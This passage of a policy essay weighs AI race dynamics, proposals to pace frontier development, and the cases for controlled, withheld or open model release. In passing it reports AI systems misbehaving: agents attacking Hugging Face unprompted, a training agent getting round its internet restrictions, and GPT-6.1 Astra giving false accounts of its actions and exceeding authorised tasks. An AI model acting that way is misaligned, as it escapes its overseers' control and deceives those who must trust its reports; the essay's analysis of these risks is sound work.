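They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, but racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. They may understate their case by giving a country that races alone a payoff of 3, since most of the dangers they describe would also threaten that country. If that payoff were 2, mutual restraint would beat racing alone and the game would be a true trust dilemma.

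They think no rival is certain to race, so they don't say what a country should do if one were. In 2025, they saw that governments were investing little in frontier models, staff were moving freely between countries and many models had open weights. They would expect none of this in a real race. They worry that a country could start a race by acting as if one had already begun.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but that only the threat of missiles would remain if cyberattacks stopped working. They prefer agreements with inspections, penalties and joint safety research.

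### When two states would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states get −*C*, where *C* is the harm from the catastrophe.

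A state's chance of winning also depends on its lead in capability and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A higher σ makes a lead matter less and reduces the benefit of racing. If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time, but if only one pauses and σ is 0.1, the state that races wins 82 per cent of the time.

If *C* is 5, two equal states that both pause can each expect 0.5 in a winner-takes-all race, while a state that races alone gets only about 0.08. Each therefore wants to pause if the other does. But against a racing rival, a state gets −0.43 by pausing and −0.33 by racing, so it would rather race. The formulas give these minimum values of *C* for states with equal capabilities:

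| Conditions | Mutual pause is an equilibrium | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust, as in the RAND study when the danger outweighs the gain from being first. Above the second threshold, each state would pause even if it expected the other to cheat.

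The incentives change when one state has a lead. If it is ahead by 0.2 in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. It prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once *C* is above about 1.4. The state behind has only a small chance of winning unless it cuts corners, and it will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. It suggests that a government in second place may need more persuading than the leader, even if both fear a catastrophe equally.

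These thresholds are a problem for the Manhattan Trap. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government considers domination by a rival as bad as losing control of AI. In a winner-takes-all race, that assumption makes *C* zero, so two equal states race. With σ at 0.1, the danger from hurrying would have to reach about 50 per cent, instead of 15, before mutual restraint became an equilibrium. The case for a trust dilemma must therefore rest on the danger of war, a very high risk of losing control, or the belief that extinction is worse than defeat.

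The pause that Roussel and colleagues model is also milder than a ban, because two states that pause still build superintelligence eventually, and without any risk. A real pause would leave some danger and delay the benefits, which would make it less attractive than the modeled one. The model leaves out third countries, elections and any chance to change course after seeing what the rival does.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity or wanted superintelligence held back until it was safe. They also cite government action in 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results. But public alarm makes restraint more likely only if it influences decision-makers, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back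 in office and has since called the concerns a hoax.

### The precedent of Asilomar

Scientists have voluntarily stopped dangerous research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they had assessed the risks. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other involved DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, and some biologists worried that the bacteria could spread cancer genes.

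Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would require stricter precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines the following year. The agency funded much of the American research, so it could withdraw money from researchers who ignored the guidelines.

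Restraint was relatively easy. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most were in universities, and many of the scientists knew one another. They gave up some months of publications by waiting. The pause covered only a few clearly defined experiments, so biologists could get on with other work.

The rules became harder to maintain once there was money at stake. Genentech, the first major company to use the new methods, was founded in 1976. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. Berg later warned in *Nature* that it would be too late for scientists to organise this kind of restraint once company researchers dominated a field.

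Frontier AI research is already in that position. It still has few developers, which should help, but they can lose customers, investors and staff after a short delay. The dangerous capability is also hard to separate from the product, because better general reasoning helps a model both write software and attack it. Governments also see AI as a source of military power. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later engineered pathogens. The moratorium shows that competing researchers can stop together, but it didn't bind a state that wanted weapons.

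### What companies and governments have proposed

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of powerful ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

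Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees, as some banks do with regulators. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and wanted governments to seek an agreement with China.

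On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and publish serious incidents.
- The government, or auditors it approves, would test models. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
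- Every frontier developer would admit independent evaluators.
- After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop a developer from training or deploying a model if its safety and security did not match its capabilities.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design or build their successors, eventually without human involvement. It would give people time to study each model before that model helped create another.

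Anthropic has begun with smaller steps of its own. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic says it needs the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's behaviour. It is also testing a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which staff can use the model for safety and security work but not for research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

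In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI can become. Their reason was that even a system with good goals might be impossible to control if nobody understood it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough before going further. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether they could still reliably monitor what a model was doing.

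OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so developers would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Perplexity can also miss skills a model gains in later training, such as using software tools. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on the measure.

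The statement does not specify who would set or enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot. OpenAI has argued elsewhere for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *openai says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

Governments have so far agreed to less. The voluntary White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, calls for its six signatories to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, so the accord covers most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones.

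After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks. Axios reported that the Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

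### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

Some people who want a slowdown think these plans are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a US law can't provide enough time. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because it would delay the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build it first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than Lifland and want a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As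 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A joint promise to delay new models could also look like a violation of US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

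A law limiting the pace of AI development would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private deal. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. In the meantime, each company can decide on its own to slow down or admit evaluators. Antitrust law therefore explains why companies haven't signed a joint pause, but not why any of them continues at full speed.

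Another objection is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic chose both dates for its pretraining delay and that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. There is some evidence that the delay was real, since Anthropic mentioned it in the October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Embedded evaluators could check training schedules and computer logs more thoroughly, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Checking Chinese developers would be much harder, since no evaluator has that kind of access to them.

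Anthropic also kept launching products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These launches weaken the claim that the company made a large sacrifice, but they don't contradict the plan, because pacing is meant to slow further gains in capability, not to stop all sales. A better test is whether Anthropic gives up revenue if the safety work isn't finished by January. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index-fund purchases may explain part of the rise.

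Critics also suspect market leaders of wanting rules that protect them from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a small company can, and a capability threshold might stop others from catching up. To address this, Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. He also opposes letting a federal law override most stricter state rules or weaken companies' liability for harm. But a waiting period would slow the leader most, because its newest model is the one it would most like to use to build the next. Who benefits will depend on the details of the rules, and a company can favour a rule out of both self-interest and real concern.

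Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different complaint about Anthropic's motives. Amodei says Anthropic encourages better safety practices by example, and that this works best when it leads the field, although he admits that leading also accelerates the race. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough and a company can set an example from second place.

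The remaining objection is that restraint sets a company back whether or not its rivals join in. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most advanced models to improve safety and security. The company says this came at a "real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether its rivals were being equally careful. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access five days earlier. OpenAI presents the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground.

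OpenAI has not said how much it lost by pausing, and it has an interest in emphasising the loss. By November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause was not ruinous. The pause and Anthropic's delay show that a company can slow down for some weeks without an agreement, but not that it could do so for the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

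## The case for releasing early under control

If developers can't slow down for much longer than the few weeks that Anthropic and OpenAI have managed, a dangerous capability will reach others anyway, and some of them may be careless with it. Supporters of early controlled release think that the careful developer who gets there first should use its lead to prepare everyone else. Their argument has six premises:

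1. Other developers will soon have the capability, or someone will steal or leak it.
2. Society copes better with a gradual arrival than with a sudden one.
3. Real use reveals faults that a developer's own tests miss.
4. Early access lets defenders prepare before attackers have the same capability.
5. Governments act once they can see what a model can do.
6. The developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access if something goes wrong.

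For a dangerous capability, the argument depends on the claims that others are close behind, that defenders benefit and that the developer keeps control. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose attackers would do 100 units of harm if they got the capability while defenders were unprepared, and 50 if defenders had had early access. Assume also that attackers have a 90 per cent chance of getting it from another source, and that a controlled release has a 10 per cent chance of giving it to them at once, before defenders have used it.

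Withholding then leads to an expected harm of 90. A controlled release leads to 10 from the cases where control fails, plus 40.5 from those where attackers get the capability later and find defenders ready. The other rows of the table change one assumption each:

| Assumption | Harm if withheld | Harm if released under control |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 50.5 |
| Only a 10 per cent chance of another source | 10 | 14.5 |
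| Early access does nothing for defenders | 90 | 91 |
| Control is certain to fail | 90 | 100 |

If any of the three claims is badly wrong, withholding is better. The calculation also holds only if the release doesn't bring rivals' models closer. And it leaves out a timing problem, since rivals have to be near enough to make waiting dangerous but far enough behind for defenders to finish their repairs.

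The remaining premises strengthen the case, but a gradual arrival protects people from a dangerous capability only if defenders use the extra time. Real use does find faults, though a developer can find some of them without outside users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a model inside the company exposed failures that earlier tests had missed.

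Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do much about AI until Mythos Preview made the danger undeniable. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. This fits Amodei's account, but a government that recognizes the danger may not do what the developer hoped, as Anthropic found when it had to shut off Fable 5 that same month.

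A developer can also warn governments without releasing anything. On 7 August, nearly four weeks before it began to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber danger. Outsiders can dismiss such a warning more easily than a model they have tried themselves, so access may still persuade people whom an announcement would not.

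### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI first tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. In February it therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

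OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks, partly through four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University selected the model's better fake news articles and showed them to people. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75 per cent of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to reproduce the ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, though people could make detection harder by changing how the model generated text.

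*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's final account, reported minimal evidence of misuse. The researchers had watched online forums where people discussed abusing the model, and found that those people had little technical skill and that the discussion had died down by May. They concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but acknowledged that watching public forums could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

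It is hard to say how much the delay achieved, because nobody compared it with an immediate full release. It may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, in which case OpenAI could have published all of it in February.

The episode is better evidence that others soon catch up. By August, students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could copy it. OpenAI's description may therefore have helped others catch up sooner.

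*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay is meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. The same worry applies to any controlled release in which the developer picks its partners.

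### Access without the weights

OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, so it could not have withdrawn the model if serious misuse had appeared later. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) therefore calls the episode selective disclosure. He notes that a model is both information, which people can copy and change, and a tool, which they can use without seeing how it works. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information private.

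Shevlane thinks developers can't achieve the same control by publishing only part of a model, because users either know too little to run it or enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The release was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot.

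His alternative has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Both are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers. With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI allowed uses such as picking keywords out of a text, banned spam, and reviewed uses involving social media posts case by case. It could watch for violations, block users and change the rules. Limiting requests also makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

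A developer that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw access only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion this way, intending to publish the weights later. Solaiman notes that they leaked after 12 days. The GPT-2 team had warned that each extra partner makes a leak more likely, at least where partners receive the model itself.

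Shevlane's argument is about how to release a model, and it applies to a late release as well as an early one. He accepts that structured access gives developers a lot of power over who can do what with their models, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

### Learning from weaker systems

The argument for releasing early came in 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was better to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each than to plan in a vacuum. Experience with "less powerful versions" would also leave fewer situations in which the world had only one chance to get things right. (An overhang argument in *Planning for AGI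 and beyond* adds that reaching AGI sooner may make its arrival more gradual, because less unused computing power will have built up.)

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment, such as helping malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A promise to be careful later offers little assurance if the company making it decides when to start and earns money until then.

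By 2025, OpenAI was calling its policy iterative deployment, which meant releasing a system, learning from its use and improving the safeguards. OpenAI said in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" for practice. It now expected progress to be continuous, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

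Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

The 2019 report supports him, since the plan it described was to use findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. If Brundage is right, GPT-2 is a precedent for releasing a model in steps, with time to study each version, rather than an example of needless delay.

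### Releasing the safety rules early

Karnofsky (2024) argues for a different kind of early release in *Developing AI Risk Management*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He wants developers to publish their safety rules while these are still rough and improve them through use. Most of these rules are if-then commitments, under which the developer will apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, provides for testing whether a model could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations. The company called the framework exploratory and expected it to change a lot.

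Nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. The possible dangers of AI are much broader and vaguer, and Karnofsky thinks it could take decades to understand them equally well. A company that tries out imperfect rules will notice what doesn't work and gather data that researchers need. Laws are harder to revise, so he suggests that they set general requirements, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies.

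Karnofsky applies this method to serious risks too. His main example is AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and he hopes that better practices will come fast enough to remove most of the danger. But he concedes that firm answers may not be possible until models that clearly pose such a risk exist, and by then the risk may already be significant. Trial and error can therefore improve the rules for handling a dangerous model, but can't guarantee they will be good enough the first time a developer needs them.

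Revision can also weaken rules. Karnofsky suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their commitments. Anthropic has revised its own often, but one of those revisions removed its promise to pause.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also has a theory of how responsible practices spread from one company to others, which Amodei calls the race to the top. If a leading developer adopts such a practice, its rivals come under pressure to match it. Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic hired came because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on rivals, which can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

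Amodei insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The theory supports early release only indirectly. A company needs to be successful enough for others to care what it does, but it could set an example just as well by holding a model back as by releasing one. However, a company that never sells its best models may find it hard to stay near the front and attract the customers and recruits through whom it influences others.

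There is some evidence that practices spread. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. His claims about recruits are harder for outsiders to check, and he has an interest in the strategy's success. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

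His larger objection is still that Anthropic's example also intensifies the race to superintelligence. In his view, only someone who believes that competent, moderately cautious companies can make AI acceptably safe should accept this tradeoff. Amodei does believe this, so they disagree mostly about how safe AI would be if every company reached the "top".

### Why the lessons of GPT-2 don't transfer

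A developer releases a weak model early so that society can learn from it. Many people use the model in different ways, some use it badly, and the developer corrects what goes wrong. With a dangerous model, the aim is to give a few defenders time to prepare before attackers catch up. Both plans can be sensible, but success with weak models is poor evidence that releasing dangerous ones will work.

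Learning from mistakes is worthwhile only when the harm they cause is tolerable. In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted society to work out its goals for AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A developer can learn from a burst of spam which filters to improve. Developers could also learn from an attack on a hospital network or a power grid, but the harm could outweigh all the benefits of the release.

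The people who might misuse a hacking model are also different. The GPT-2 team could see amateurs on public forums and found that most of them lacked the skill to do harm. With a hacking model, the risk comes from criminal groups and intelligence services as well as amateurs. These groups don't discuss their plans in public, so a few months without visible misuse would be much less reassuring.

Restricting access makes a dangerous release safer, but also less informative. Faults emerge when many people use a system in ways its developer never thought of, and fifty carefully chosen organisations will find fewer of them than millions of customers. How people can prepare also depends on the danger. Someone who learns to distrust a fluent article is better prepared for the next one, whereas a software company has to find each flaw, fix it and distribute the fix.

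OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities may appear once models get somewhat better at predicting text, but he doesn't know what they would be, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

OpenAI learned how to write agreements with outside testers when it released GPT-2, and how to monitor customers and enforce rules when it released GPT-3. A developer needs both skills for a controlled release. But whether such a release protects anyone depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers find them, and neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 provided evidence about that.

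### How the developers' reasoning changed in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that more use of AI would generally lead to good and that it wanted to promote that use. It has since added conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It planned to offer the model widely but restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders.

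OpenAI used several layers of protection because no single one was reliable enough. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the company also scans requests and monitors accounts.

In September, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. The company still believes in learning from use, but it now delays wider use of its most capable models until the safeguards pass.

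OpenAI has also moved some of that learning from public release to internal use. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company says it will need AI systems to work alongside its own researchers to make enough progress on safety. Internal use can provide that help without a public release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, applies safeguards to the pace of development as well as to release.

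Anthropic at first loosened its access rules, making Fable 5 generally available in June. At the same time, Amodei was asking for outside limits on such decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that independent testers examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. By November he wanted similar checks on training and internal use.

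Google DeepMind had already tied stronger safeguards to test results in its 2024 framework. All three companies thus treat release as something a model has to qualify for, although each has so far set most of its own standards. Some models may never qualify. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some next-generation models might never reach the public, Exame reported.

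## The cases for withholding and for open release

Some critics of controlled release think a developer should keep a dangerous model from outsiders altogether, because the developer can't fully revoke access after granting it. Others think the developer should publish the model's weights, because a few companies shouldn't decide who may use such a powerful technology.

### Keeping a finished model back

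The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and ideas as soon as they had them. His main worry was that the leading developer would lose the option of pausing. A developer that has built a very powerful AI system might need another six months to make and test the controls. It can take those months if its rivals are far behind, but if they all have the same algorithms and differ only in data and computing power, one of them will overtake it while it waits.

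Openness could also rule out any safeguard that makes a system less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer could accept that handicap for a while if it had a long lead, but not in a close race. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

A developer that offers a model only through its servers reveals much less than one that publishes code. Rivals still learn that the capability is possible and can study the model's answers, and the developer can't take back what they learn. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. He sees little reason to hide safety techniques. A developer could therefore keep a model secret and still publish what it learns about controlling it.

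A release is harder to reverse once customers have built their work around the model, because the company loses revenue and goodwill by withdrawing it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, and might have refused to restore it if it had. Still, a company can more easily withhold a model that nobody relies on yet.

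Anthropic withheld its first Claude model. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and the rush to build chatbots had begun. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but its restraint can have delayed that rush by a few months at most.

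OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, more because of how the model behaved than because of how criminals might use it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave false accounts of its actions, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, however, it also wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to leave a job unfinished.

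OpenAI therefore chose not to release a more capable model during a commercial race. But it hoped to reuse the underlying model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted. A company can evidently hold back one version until it has a better one, but it is much less certain that it would hold back a whole generation of models for years.

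### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding a capability works only if every developer that has it withholds it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why at least one developer is likely to release it even if every developer cares only about the common good.

Suppose five developers have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent of the time, at least one of them releases the model. For *n* developers who each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

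| Number of developers | Chance that someone releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The developers' average opinion may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic developer decides whether release happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the bidder who values the item most highly wins and so tends to overpay.

The 41 per cent figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently. Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they will often be wrong together. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent. But the calculation also leaves out the money developers earn from releases, which could make each of them more likely to err. The curse is milder when someone can undo the action, so it is a bigger problem for open weights than for a hosted model.

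It can also work against restraint. If a pause is a good idea but needs all five developers to agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be enough, because people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share.

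A developer that can't consult the others can allow for its own optimism by asking what it would think of the release if it knew that everyone else had decided against it. Its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires in an example where the true value of an action is usually within about 1 of zero and each estimate is typically off by about as much. A single actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mostly affects people who ignore their own fallibility.

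The remaining option is to defer to the group, through a law, a vote or a guess at how a vote would go. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly approve the release less than 1 per cent of the time. A developer that loses the vote can keep its opinion as long as it doesn't act on it.

It is less clear who should vote. If only developers with the capability take part, the vote leaves out those that chose not to build it because they thought it too dangerous, as well as everyone else the release would affect. If each country follows its own laws, the same problem reappears between countries, because the most permissive government decides.

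Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own principle, that many advances began with someone who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle because of this history. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because most people were too deferential. Frontier developers have strong incentives to go first, so they are unlikely to be too deferential about releases. The objection is stronger for an employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model.

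### Whether someone else will release it anyway

Developers can defend a risky release by saying that someone else would have done the same. In the five-developer example, a developer that rightly believes a release would do harm faces a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will release. If it releases its own model for this reason, it makes a harmful release certain. If all five reason this way, each helps to create the danger it is responding to, and they may all release the model even though none of them thinks it is safe.

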